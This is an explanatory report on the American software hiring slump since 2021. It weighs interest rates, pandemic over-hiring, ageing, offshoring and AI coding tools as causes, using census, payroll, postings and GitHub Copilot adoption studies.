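If interest rates caused the slump, software hiring should have fallen when rates rose and recovered when rates fell, and the jobs most sensitive to borrowing costs should have declined the most. The timing fits this explanation fairly well in 2022 and 2023 but poorly after that, and the evidence on sensitivity is mostly against it.

### Interest rates, hiring and AI tools since 2021

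The Federal Reserve sets a target for the rate that banks charge each other for overnight loans, and other borrowing costs tend to follow. The Fed raised the target eleven times between March 2022 and July 2023, according to its *Open Market Operations*, and then cut it six times between September 2024 and December 2025.

The Fed changed direction again in September 2026, when all twelve voting members backed a quarter-point rate increase, the first since July 2023, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026). They expected inflation of 3.7 percent for the year, well above their 2 percent goal. In October they voted 10–2 to leave the rate alone, and traders were betting on another increase in December, according to Gioino's *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms* (2026).

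The table sets these changes beside the main events in software hiring and AI. The postings figures are from Indeed's index.

| Date | Fed's target rate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 0–0.25% | Companies hire software engineers at about twice the 2016 rate |
| March 2022 | 0.25–0.50% | Rates start to rise, with software postings near their peak of 233.8 |
| November 2022 | 3.75–4.00% | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
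| July 2023 | 5.25–5.50% | Rates reach their peak |
| September 2024 | 4.75–5.00% | The Fed makes its first cut |
| May 2025 | 4.25–4.50% | Software postings reach their low of 61.1 as coding agents spread |
| December 2025 | 3.50–3.75% | The Fed makes its last cut |
| June 2026 | 3.50–3.75% | Young workers' employment in AI-exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace |
| September 2026 | 3.75–4.00% | The Fed raises rates again |
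| November 2026 | 3.75–4.00% | Software postings are back up to 81.6 |

Software postings began to fall almost as soon as interest rates rose, but their response to rate cuts was much less clear. The Fed had cut rates by one percentage point by the end of 2024, yet postings kept falling until May 2025. They then began to rise while the Fed was holding rates steady, four months before the next cut, and were still rising after the rate increase in September 2026.

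A delayed response to interest rates could explain this. Ma and Zimmermann found that venture funding responds to rates over one to three years, so the cuts of late 2024 could have started a recovery in mid-2025. Investors may also have anticipated the 2022 increases, which would explain why postings fell so quickly. But with only one cycle to study, it is hard to test an explanation in which postings respond immediately to rate increases but take eight months to respond to cuts.

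Interest rates have not fallen far enough to test whether low rates would revive software hiring. By November 2026, the Fed had reversed only 1.5 of the 5.25 percentage points by which it had raised rates. Its rate was then the same as when ChatGPT came out four years earlier.

Longer-term rates probably matter more than overnight rates to an investor who expects to wait ten years for a startup to pay off. Yields on two- to ten-year government debt rose by about 0.35 percentage points in the weeks before the September 2026 meeting, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). Market commentators attributed part of the rise to heavy borrowing by companies building AI infrastructure. If they are right, this borrowing is raising the cost of money for everyone else, including software companies that want to hire.

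### Young workers in official records

Researchers need records of whom employers hired to see whether they treated young workers differently. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Lee Tucker, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, official figures drawn from administrative records that link workers to their employers.

Tucker divided the economy into cells, each covering one industry in one state, such as insurance in Ohio, and ranked them by AI exposure. After statistical adjustments, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It stayed stable in less exposed industries.

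Tucker's result supports the Stanford payroll study with data that do not depend on which companies use ADP. Its main drawback is that Tucker compares industries rather than occupations, so a young programmer at a hospital counts as a health care worker, and a receptionist at a software company counts as part of the software industry. The 12 percent figure is therefore not an estimate for programmers. A few sectors also dominate the most exposed fifth, though Tucker found the same association between AI exposure and falling youth employment within most sectors.

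Most of the fall in employment came from a lasting drop in hires that began as soon as ChatGPT came out. Firms hire to expand or to replace people who have left, which Tucker calls backfill hiring. Job gains and backfill hires both fell abruptly for young workers compared with older workers in the same industries. Firms were therefore creating fewer jobs for young workers and were also less likely to replace a young worker who left with another.

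The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but Tucker attributes the recovery to shrinking employment. The rate is the number of hires divided by the number of people employed, so it can recover even if the number of hires doesn't. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 young workers and hires 300 a year, a rate of 30 percent. If employment falls to 880 and hires to 264, the rate is 30 percent again, even though 36 fewer people got a job.

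### How much of the gap comes from interest rates

Tucker estimates that interest rates explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline through mid-2025. If that share applies to the 12 percent fall, interest rates account for at most 3 percentage points of it. The other 9 or more could be due to AI, remote work or changes in education.

The estimate comes from a method called historical decomposition. The Fed usually raises rates because of something happening in the economy, so a simple comparison would mix up the effect of the increase with the effect of whatever prompted it. Economists therefore look only at surprises, meaning the part of each change that economic conditions or market expectations did not predict. They estimate how employment typically responds one quarter after a surprise, two quarters after, and so on, a technique known as local projections. Then they multiply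 each surprise that actually occurred by the response for the time that has passed since, and add up the results:

effect in quarter t = b₀ × s(t) + b₁ × s(t − 1) + b₂ × s(t − 2) + …

Here s(t) is the surprise in quarter t, and b₂ is the effect on employment two quarters after a surprise of one percentage point.

Suppose an unexpected one-point rise in interest rates lowers young workers' employment in exposed industries, relative to other industries, by 1 percent after one year and 2 percent after two. If the Fed raised rates by half a point more than expected two years ago, and did so again one year ago, the total effect today is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 percent. If relative employment fell by 12 percent, the unexpected increases explain an eighth of the fall.

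People who blame interest rates can fairly object that the one-quarter estimate leaves out the many increases that investors had come to expect by the time they happened, which also make borrowing expensive. But Tucker also found that industries with high AI exposure are not especially sensitive to rate surprises on average, whether in employment, hiring or separations. Their response to expected increases is probably also similar to that of other industries, in which case neither surprises nor expected increases would create much of a gap between the two groups.

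A bigger limitation is that the estimate covers only the gap between exposed and less exposed industries, not the whole fall in hiring. If higher rates cut hiring of young people by a fifth in every industry, they would explain none of the gap. Interest rates could therefore have caused much of the slump in software hiring even if they explain no more than a quarter of young workers' relative decline.

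The calculation also leaves out over-hiring, which would have reduced hiring in 2022 whatever the Fed did.

### Whether AI-exposed jobs are sensitive to interest rates

The Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that AI-exposed occupations suffered because they are concentrated in industries that depend on cheap capital. The Stanford team tested this argument in a February 2026 note.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used scores from a 2020 study by Zens and colleagues that measure how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. They found that occupations more exposed to AI were somewhat less sensitive to rates. Construction jobs, for example, are very sensitive to rates but have little exposure to AI.

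The team also split occupations into two halves by sensitivity to interest rates. In both halves, young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs did worse than average. The August 2026 revision of the payroll study adjusted for rate sensitivity directly. In firms with records going back to 2018, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. In the larger group of firms with records from 2021, it narrowed from 19.3 to 17.4 points.

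These results would be close to decisive if the rate-sensitivity scores were better. The scores group occupations more coarsely than the AI exposure scores do, and they don't distinguish young workers from older ones, who may be less sensitive to rates. They are also based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods. When rates rise, people put off buying houses and cars, and builders and factory workers lose their jobs. The scores may miss a software startup that stops hiring because it can't raise more money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may imperfectly capture how the 2022 increases affected knowledge workers.

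Tucker's finding deserves more weight because it covers hiring and separations as well as employment. Since the two approaches agree, AI-exposed jobs as a whole are probably not unusually sensitive to interest rates.

Software could still be an exception, with interest rates explaining more than a quarter of the fall in young programmers' employment. Most people in AI-exposed jobs are not programmers, and many of them work for accounting firms and call centres, which do not depend on venture capital. An average across all exposed jobs is therefore a poor guide to software startups.

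### Whether the decline began in 2022 or 2024

The two research groups date the decline differently. Tucker found an abrupt break in hiring when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The February note reports that once the Stanford team controlled for firm-wide changes, the most exposed young workers fell noticeably behind only in 2024. The note therefore attributes the earlier declines at least partly to other causes.

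Part of the difference comes from measuring hires in one case and employment in the other. Employment falls gradually even when hiring drops suddenly. Suppose an industry hires only 22-year-olds and starts hiring 14 percent fewer of them. Its employment of 22-to-24-year-olds will be down by about 5 percent after one year and 12 percent after two and a half.

The controls probably matter too. Tucker compares industries, so if the exposed ones had more companies that froze hiring in late 2022, those freezes could contribute to the break. The Stanford regression controls for freezes that affect all of a firm's young workers equally. But its estimate for the most exposed fifth weakened in the August revision, so the 2024 starting date is less certain too.

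An immediate break is hard to blame on AI, because companies had no easy way to replace junior workers with ChatGPT in its first few weeks. Managers might have paused hiring to see what the new tools could do, but they had other reasons to pause that winter. The Fed had just raised rates by 3.75 percentage points in under eight months, and Meta announced its layoffs the month ChatGPT came out. Quarterly figures can't separate the effects of events this close together.

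The payroll records suggest a more gradual change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated the share of new hires who were young in each year. The table compares how this share changed relative to 2019 across occupations. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, associated with one standard deviation more AI exposure.

| Year | Change in young workers' share of hires |
|---|---|
| 2018 | −0.43 |
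| 2019 | 0 |
| 2020 | −0.10 |
| 2021 | −0.17 |
| 2022 | −0.48 |
| 2023 | −0.76 |
| 2024 | −0.81 |
| 2025 | −1.06 |

ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022, so it probably had little to do with that year's fall. The fall may also be ordinary variation, since the 2022 figure is close to the one for 2018. From 2023, the shift away from young hires was larger than in any earlier year. The margins of error are up to 0.6 points either way, so the overall trend is more informative than year-to-year changes.

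*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 research review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, says that causes other than AI are plausible for the fall in young workers' hiring around 2022, but that AI is a more plausible cause by 2024, when the tools were better and more companies used them.

Interest rates and over-hiring are therefore still good explanations for the first two years of the slump, but they explain the later years much less well. Young workers in AI-exposed jobs were still falling further behind in June 2026, even though the Fed had cut rates by 1.75 percentage points by then. The delayed effects of higher rates could explain this only if they had kept growing for almost three years after the Fed stopped raising rates in July 2023, and had outweighed the effects of the cuts.

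### Whether ageing explains the fall

Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age group most even if employers treat all ages alike. This is a serious problem for studies of employment but a much smaller one for studies of hires.

Suppose an industry normally hires 100 young and 100 older workers a year. A hiring freeze that applied equally to all ages might cut both numbers to 60. Employment of young people would then fall sharply as workers aged out of the group and fewer replaced them, but young hires would not fall relative to older ones. If the industry instead hired 50 young and 70 older workers, ageing could not explain the difference. Tucker's comparison within industries shows that young hires did fall relative to older ones, so ageing alone can't explain the drop in young people's employment.

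Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a weaker reply: they found no meaningful change in how quickly workers were ageing out of each age group. But the ageing argument requires only that workers keep ageing out at the usual rate while companies hire fewer replacements.

The best evidence for software itself comes from job advertisements, which ageing can't affect. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Modestino and Cheng, 2026) finds that in Lightcast's American postings, advertisements for junior software developers fell by 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release. The relative decline was smaller in related technical occupations and absent in mechanical engineering.

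Iscenko and Curto Millet found no comparable gap in Lightcast's postings, but they looked at all highly exposed occupations together.

A 15 percent decline in junior postings relative to senior ones is also small compared with the total fall in software postings. If senior postings fell by 60 percent, for example, junior postings would have fallen by 66 percent. Most of the collapse would have affected junior and senior engineers alike, as we would expect if companies were short of money or had hired too many people.

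The extra fall in junior openings could also be partly cyclical. When experienced engineers are out of work, a company can hire one for a job it would once have given to a graduate. Modestino and Cheng found that experience requirements rose mainly because employers asked for more experience within the same job titles. AI could cause this, but so could a surplus of experienced applicants. Mechanical engineering is an imperfect comparison because it probably did not have the same hiring boom or the surplus that followed.

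Backfill hiring poses a similar problem because it depends on how many people leave. Young workers tend to change jobs more often than older ones, so fewer junior positions open up when people stop quitting. Comparing young with older hires therefore rules out ageing as the whole explanation, but not a slump that makes employers prefer experience.

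## Whether programmers lost ground across the whole economy

Comparing young workers with older ones can't show whether employers want fewer programmers in total, because a company that replaced every junior programmer with a senior one would employ as many as before. Crane and Soto instead looked at programmers of all ages to find out whether programming jobs had slowed only because the industries that employ programmers had slowed.

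Comparing programmers with other workers helps separate the explanations for the slump. If software companies shrank because interest rates rose or the pandemic boom ended, their accountants and salespeople should have suffered along with their engineers. If AI took over programming work, the engineers should have fared worse than their colleagues.

### Who counts as a coder

Crane and Soto studied a group they call coders. O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, rates the importance of computer programming to most occupations on a scale from 1 to 5. Computer programmers score 4.75 and mechanical engineers about 2.5. Crane and Soto set the cutoff for coders at 2.76, and the resulting group held 3.7 percent of American jobs in 2022, or about 5.7 million.

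Software developers make up only 37 percent of these coders, and computer programmers another 8 percent. Most of the rest are computer scientists, web developers and similar workers, but the group also includes physicists and people who program machine tools. Findings about coders are therefore only a rough guide to software engineers.

Developers were nearly excluded because O*NET has no programming score for them, and a model estimated it at 2.28 from their official list of tasks. Crane and Soto replaced that estimate with a 4 because developers often mention writing code when they describe their jobs in a Census survey.

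The industry that employs the most coders is computer systems design, which consists largely of contractors that build and run software for other organisations. Crane and Soto put its share of coders at about 40 percent in their text and 33 percent in their table. Either way, the typical coder does not work for a technology giant. Software publishers employ only about 1 percent of coders in these data, though that is probably too low. The data rely on workers to report their own industry, whereas official figures from employers put about 10 percent of developers at software publishers.

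### Separating coders from their industries

Coder employment grew about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT came out and about 1 percent a year afterwards. These figures come from the monthly household survey, which Crane and Soto rescaled to match the more reliable employment totals that employers report.

To find out how much of the slowdown came from the industries, they calculated how fast coder employment would have grown if it had kept pace with other jobs in the same industries:

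expected growth = (share of coders in industry 1 × growth of industry 1) + (share of coders in industry 2 × growth of industry 2) + …

Suppose 60 percent of programmers work in software and 40 percent in banking. In one year, software companies cut their other staff by 5 percent while banks increase theirs by 5 percent.

| Industry | Share of all coders | Growth of other jobs | Contribution to expected growth |
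|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 60% | −5% | −3 |
| Banking | 40% | +5% | +2 |
| Total | 100% | | −1 |

If employment in an industry falls by 1 percent and coder employment there falls by 4 percent, the industry's decline explains only 1 point of the coders' fall. Something specific to coders must explain the other 3 points, by making companies employ fewer of them relative to their colleagues. Crane and Soto made this calculation for every industry and month, then linked the results into a single series to compare with actual coder employment.

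Before ChatGPT was released, coders had been falling behind this benchmark by about 1 percent a year. Afterwards they fell behind about 3 percentage points a year faster. On this measure, most of the slowdown was therefore specific to coders rather than a result of working in struggling industries.

Crane and Soto checked the method on older cases. It correctly attributed most of the long decline in the number of American sewing machine operators to the shrinking textile industry. For telephone operators and bookkeepers, it showed large losses specific to the occupation, as we would expect when a machine takes over the work. They also ran the calculation on the fifth of jobs least exposed to AI and found no significant change after ChatGPT, except when they left out 2022 and 2023.

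The slowdown was probably milder for software developers than for the rest of the group. When Crane and Soto excluded developers, the estimated slowdown rose from 3.2 to 4.2 points a year. This fits the official counts, in which developers have gained jobs since 2022 while computer programmers have lost them.

### Half a million missing jobs

A loss of 3 percent a year for three years, starting from 5.7 million, comes to about 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto warn against concluding that AI eliminated half a million jobs. Coder employment rose over the period, so these are mostly jobs that companies never created, and many of the people who would have filled them presumably found other work. Some may be using their coding skills under another title, such as manager. The estimate also leaves out any jobs that AI created elsewhere by making companies more productive.

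The trend in programmers' average pay did not change in 2022, but as with young developers' pay, having fewer low-paid beginners could be keeping the average up.

The true three-year shortfall could be well below 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto left coders out when measuring each industry's growth, so that a fall in coding jobs would not lower the benchmark. When they included coders, the estimate dropped from 3.2 to 2.2 points a year. At 2 points a year, the shortfall is about 340,000 jobs.

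The benchmark also seems to overstate growth in the industries themselves. Subtracting one set of Crane and Soto's estimates from the other implies that, in the industries with the most coders, other jobs grew by almost 6 percent a year after ChatGPT's release. But the much larger survey of employers shows that total employment in roughly the same industries shrank by 1 percent a year.

Noise in the household survey may explain the discrepancy. Suppose two industries each employ half of all coders. Sampling error makes other jobs in the first industry appear to fall from 100 to 80 while those in the second appear to rise from 80 to 100, and the next month both return to their original levels. The average change is +2.5 percent each month (a fall of 20 percent and a rise of 25), so after two months the benchmark has gained about 5 percent even though actual employment hasn't changed.

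This drift cancels out if it was equally large before and after ChatGPT, and the test on the least exposed jobs suggests that it mostly cancelled out. But in the employer survey, growth in these coder-heavy industries slowed by about 5 points, while the benchmark slowed by only 2.7. Using the employer figures would cut the slowdown specific to coders in these industries from 3.6 points to perhaps 2 or less. The comparison is rough because the two surveys don't group industries identically, but it suggests that industry troubles explain more of the slowdown than Crane and Soto's main estimate implies.

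### Whether growth before 2022 was normal

Any estimate of a slowdown depends on the growth rate it is measured against. Before ChatGPT, coder employment was growing by 4.9 percent a year and total private employment by about 1.3 percent. At those rates, coders would have doubled their share of American jobs in about 20 years. Some slowing was likely eventually, even without AI.

Part of the raw slowdown may come from measuring growth in percentages. Crane and Soto say coder employment rose roughly in a straight line before the pandemic, but their regression assumes steady percentage growth. An occupation that adds 200,000 jobs every year grows by 5 percent when it has 4 million workers and by only 3.5 percent when it has 5.7 million. The comparison with other jobs in the same industries is less open to this objection, since employment in those jobs may follow a straight line too.

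The hiring boom is the bigger worry. Crane and Soto left out January 2020 to June 2021 in one test and 2022 and 2023 in another, and the slowdown specific to coders was still 3 points or more in both. But neither test removes the whole boom, because the first keeps late 2021, when the boom was near its height, and the second keeps all of 2021.

Crane and Soto reply that coder employment had only just returned to its pre-pandemic trend by late 2022, so there was no over-hiring to correct. But they also find that employment in the coder-heavy industries was exactly on its pre-pandemic trend by 2025, which they accept is consistent with a return to trend after over-hiring. A few more years of slow growth would be much harder to explain that way.

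The timing is ambiguous as well. The gap between coders and their benchmark did not widen noticeably until mid-2024, which is consistent with AI as the cause. But a statistical test found a break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings for AI-exposed occupations peaked at about the same time, in spring 2022. Crane and Soto suspect that the test could not separate the end of the pandemic from the arrival of ChatGPT. The test also found an unexplained break in October 2017, so it may not deserve much weight either way.

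The result also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates still showed a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant. With the larger group, the main estimate was 1.9 points a year, and its margin of error included zero.

### Other causes that would look the same

Something other than AI could cause a shock specific to coders. The method assumes that when an industry grows or shrinks for ordinary reasons, it keeps the same mix of workers. Software companies may not behave like that. If a company hired too many engineers in 2021 but the right number of accountants, it would later need to cut back only on engineers. And when borrowing gets expensive, a company can shelve a new product and stop hiring people to build it, while its payroll department has as much to do as before. In both cases,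 coders would fall behind their colleagues even if AI had no effect.

Offshoring would produce the same pattern. Data entry clerks, one of the historical examples, declined in number while the industries employing them stayed in the United States. Crane and Soto think the internet and offshoring were possible causes. Their method detects the decline but can't show whether the work moved to India or was automated.

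The 2022 tax change is another possible cause, because it made software development more expensive but not most other work. Coders also fell behind by about 3 points a year in industries that employ relatively few of them, which Crane and Soto find encouraging because the tax rule should matter less there. This is also some evidence that over-hiring by software companies wasn't the whole cause.

Companies may also have slowed hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, even though it couldn't yet. In that case AI would have caused the slowdown, but some of the jobs could come back if the tools turned out worse than expected.

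### Studies that find no clear effect

Several studies of the whole workforce find little sign of an effect from AI. The best known comes from the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, which tracks whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure had barely moved in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Unemployed people were not increasingly likely to come from exposed jobs either. The Budget Lab still found no clear link between AI and employment on 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

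Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in a report for Anthropic, compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among workers whose jobs involve almost no AI use. Computer programmers were the most exposed occupation on their list, with AI covering 75 percent of their tasks. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

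Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment because it measures harm directly. But they estimate that their method can't detect a difference smaller than about 1 percentage point. If all coders are in the most exposed quarter of workers, they make up about 15 percent of that group. Their unemployment rate could rise from 3 to nearly 10 percent before the group's rate rose by 1 point.

Unemployment can also miss people who have never had a programming job, such as new graduates, because they don't count as unemployed programmers. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, find a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. Their employment is falling mainly because fewer people are moving straight into work from outside the workforce, as many graduates do.

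Exposed and unexposed workers also differ greatly in other ways. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2025) notes that highly exposed workers are better paid, better educated and less often unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory found that they earned 47 percent more than workers with no exposure. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT came out. A strong market for educated workers could hide some damage from AI, and a weak one could exaggerate it.

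Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* (2026) points out that researchers also don't fully agree on which jobs are exposed to AI. Crane and Soto compared a measure of what AI could do with a measure of what people use it for, and the two overlapped on only about half of the workers in the most exposed fifth. This is less of a problem for programmers, because both measures put more than 98 percent of them in that fifth.

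### How large an effect these studies could miss

A study that finds no clear effect is reassuring only if it would have detected a serious one. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) calculates how large an effect such studies could have missed.

American workers spent between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and said it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Even if employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, total employment would be only about 2 percent lower, a drop that is easy to miss.

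Meng and Chen express the effect as a response per unit of AI time:

response = percentage fall in employment ÷ percentage of work time spent using AI

Workers reported saving about 0.36 hours for every hour they spent with AI. If workers in an occupation spend 10 percent of their hours with AI, they save 3.6 percent of their hours. An employer that turned all of the saved time into job cuts would need 3.6 percent fewer people, a response of 0.36 percent for each 1 percent of hours spent with AI.

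Meng and Chen then made their own version of the Budget Lab's comparison, using household survey data from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment grew about 1 percent more in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones, but the margin of error ran from about 5 percent less to about 8 percent more.

Their figures imply that people in the more exposed occupations spend roughly 13 percentage points more of their time using AI. A 5 percent fall in employment would therefore be a fall of about 0.39 percent for each extra percentage point. If employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would have fallen by a little under 5 percent, which is just inside the margin of error. The data are therefore equally compatible with employers having cut a job for every job's worth of time that AI saved and with AI having created jobs.

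A similar comparison, modelled on work by the Stanford economist Bharat Chandar, gave an upper limit of 0.45, against 0.35 for full conversion. Meng and Chen also looked at employment growth in 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025, comparing each occupation with others of the same broad type. More exposed occupations grew slightly less, but the difference could easily be chance. When occupations were compared across all types, the more exposed ones did clearly worse, but there were signs of the same pattern between 2016 and 2019, when AI can't have been responsible.

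The difference between 0.39 and 0.36 is small, and Meng and Chen made several of their choices after seeing the results. In an earlier round of calculations, one variant ruled out full conversion, but that result disappeared when they ran many more simulations. They also had to assume, without direct evidence, that time spent using AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. These problems make their exact limit unreliable, but they don't change the general conclusion that these surveys are too imprecise to show that AI has had no effect on employment.

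### What this means for programmers

Meng and Chen's limit is an average for all kinds of exposed work, and it assumes every occupation responds to AI in the same way. Programmers use AI far more than most workers, so they could have lost many jobs while accountants and lawyers lost none. The limit does not mean AI could have cut programming jobs by 39 percent, or that employers turned the time programmers saved into job cuts.

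The economy-wide studies would probably not have detected a loss of coding jobs on the scale estimated. Coders make up about 20 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth. If the estimate of 500,000 missing jobs is right, coder employment is about 9 percent lower than it would have been, but this reduces employment in the whole exposed group by less than 2 percent. Meng and Chen's margin of error is several times larger than that effect. The Budget Lab's researchers acknowledge that their own method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would detect a burning house.

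Crane and Soto's findings are therefore compatible with the null results, but only theirs are specific enough to reveal much about programmers. They found that American employers kept adding coding jobs after 2022, but more slowly than before, and that the technology industry's troubles probably don't explain the whole slowdown. A slowdown of 2 points a year seems at least as likely as the 3 they estimate. AI is a good candidate for the part that began in 2024, but their evidence can't separate its effect from those of offshoring and earlier overhiring of engineers.

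## Whether firms that adopt AI coding tools hire fewer programmers

Economy-wide figures can't isolate AI's effect, partly because they don't show which employers use it. Comparing firms that bought an AI coding tool with firms that didn't should help, since both faced the same interest rates and tax rules. But firms that buy such tools early are unusual in other ways.

Raymond and Dillon's November 2026 study handles this problem best. They estimate that buying GitHub Copilot led firms to hire roughly 40 percent fewer junior software engineers within a year, without any detectable increase in departures.

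Copilot is an AI assistant that suggests code as an engineer types and answers questions about a program. GitHub began selling it to large companies in January 2023. Raymond and Dillon matched GitHub's sales records to employment histories from Revelio Labs, a data company that relies mainly on LinkedIn profiles. Their data cover 5,414 firms from January 2021 to June 2025. These firms employ about 38 percent of the American programming workforce, broadly defined to include systems administrators and computer managers. By June 2025, 62 percent of the firms had bought Copilot.

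### Why simple comparisons mislead

Raymond and Dillon first made the obvious comparisons to show how they go wrong. The table gives the results for technical workers, including software, data, cybersecurity and infrastructure engineers.

| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after each firm bought Copilot | −5% | +2% |
| Eventual buyers and other firms, before and after ChatGPT | −10% | +7% |

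At the same firms in the same years, hiring data alone would suggest that AI destroys technical jobs, while headcount data alone would suggest that it creates them.

The hiring boom explains the contradiction. Firms that later bought Copilot had grown by 10.5 percent in the year to September 2022, compared with 5.4 percent for the others, and their hiring then slowed more sharply. Suppose a company has 100 engineers and 15 leave every year. In the boom it hires 40, which takes it to 125. The next year it hires 15 and stays at 125. Its hiring has fallen by more than 60 percent, but it has a quarter more engineers than before the boom. If it happened to buy Copilot between those two years, a simple comparison would make it look as if Copilot had caused both changes.

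Hiring also fell at firms that never bought Copilot. Their monthly hiring rate dropped from 2.7 percent in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Across the whole sample, technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before companies could buy the tool.

### Contract reviews set before Copilot existed

To get around this, Raymond and Dillon used firms' routines for buying software, which led some firms to buy Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to how fast they were growing.

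Every firm in the study already paid GitHub to store and manage its code, and reviewed that contract about once a year. During a review, the firm's legal, security and purchasing staff are already dealing with GitHub's salespeople, so adding a new product is fairly easy. At any other time, a manager who wants Copilot has to make a separate business case and wait for each of those departments to approve it.

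GitHub's records from December 2022 show when each firm's next review was due. A firm due in February 2023 had an easy opportunity to buy Copilot eight months before a firm due in October, and nobody had chosen either date with Copilot in mind. Raymond and Dillon could therefore compare, within the same month, firms that had reached their review with firms that had not.

The reviews clearly led firms to buy Copilot. About 4 percent of firms without Copilot bought it in each month before their review, and the share jumped in the month of the review. A year later, reviewed firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

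The dates weren't perfectly random. GitHub's salespeople had originally pursued their biggest customers early in the year, so firms with early reviews tended to be larger. The two groups were similar in other respects, such as earlier hiring, growth and the share of junior staff. Allowing large and small firms, or different industries, to follow separate trends barely changed the results.

### From reviewed firms to firms that bought Copilot

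A year after their review, firms were hiring about 7 percent fewer technical workers than they otherwise would have. This is an average over all reviewed firms. It includes those that would have bought Copilot anyway and those that still hadn't bought it, and the review should have made no difference to either. If only about one firm in five bought Copilot because of the review, hiring at those firms must have fallen by about five times the average:

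effect of Copilot on hiring = effect of review on hiring ÷ effect of review on adoption

With the quarterly estimates, this is −0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.34. The effects on hiring are differences in logarithms, and the average firm hired about 55 technical workers a quarter before Copilot. An effect of −0.073 is therefore a fall of 7 percent, to about 51, across all reviewed firms. An effect of −0.34 is a fall of 29 percent, to about 39, at the firms that bought Copilot because of the review.

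The calculation assumes that reviews affect hiring only by getting firms to buy Copilot. Its result also applies only to the firms that the reviews persuaded. Adopting Copilot may have affected hiring differently at enthusiastic firms that bought it as soon as they could.

The 29 percent estimate has a wide margin of error, from a fall of 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent. The evidence that hiring fell at all is somewhat stronger. In monthly data, reviewed firms were hiring 7.6 percent fewer technical workers after a year, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The estimates also differ slightly between versions. In slides from July 2026, Raymond and Dillon estimated that junior software engineering hires fell by 45 percent.

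Firms cut hiring, but departures of technical workers showed no clear change, and the monthly data rule out an increase of more than about 12 percent at reviewed firms. Technical headcount also changed little. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so hiring 7.6 percent fewer means about 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2 percent of the technical staff. Raymond and Dillon's direct estimate is a 1.6 percent fall in headcount, too small to distinguish from zero.

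Firms also seem to have wanted fewer people rather than struggled to find them. Reviewed firms had about 14 percent fewer technical vacancies open after a year (a borderline result) and took about as long as before to fill them.

### Junior jobs that consist mostly of coding

Raymond and Dillon then asked which technical jobs had changed. They used an AI model to estimate how much of each job was coding, based on LinkedIn descriptions of jobs that began before Copilot's launch. Software engineers scored highest, at 47 percent, followed by application developers, data engineers and quality-assurance engineers. Infrastructure engineers scored 19 percent, cybersecurity engineers 15 percent, and systems and design engineers less than 10 percent.

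At reviewed firms, junior hiring in the four coding-heavy jobs fell by about 16 percent relative to junior hiring in the other four, with a margin of error running from roughly 7 to 25 percent. This is the study's most reliable result. (Junior here means the two lowest of Revelio's seven seniority levels, which depend on job title, work history and age.) Hiring did not fall noticeably more in coding-heavy jobs as a whole, or among juniors as a whole.

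The table shows the estimated effects at firms that bought Copilot because of a review.

| Group | Change in quarterly hiring | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All technical workers | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

Raymond and Dillon detected no change in the hiring of experienced engineers, but the third row shows that they could have missed a large increase or decrease.

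In experiments, beginners usually gain the most speed from AI tools, but this may not lead firms to hire more of them. Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior coding work is easy to separate from the rest of a project, so senior engineers can give it to Copilot instead. Senior engineers' own coding is harder to separate from designing systems and coordinating with other teams.

The estimates imply that the share of junior technical hires in coding-heavy jobs would fall from 72 to 52 percent at firms that adopt Copilot. The other 48 percent would start in fields such as infrastructure and cybersecurity. Big firms could therefore start hiring graduates again without restoring entry-level programming jobs.

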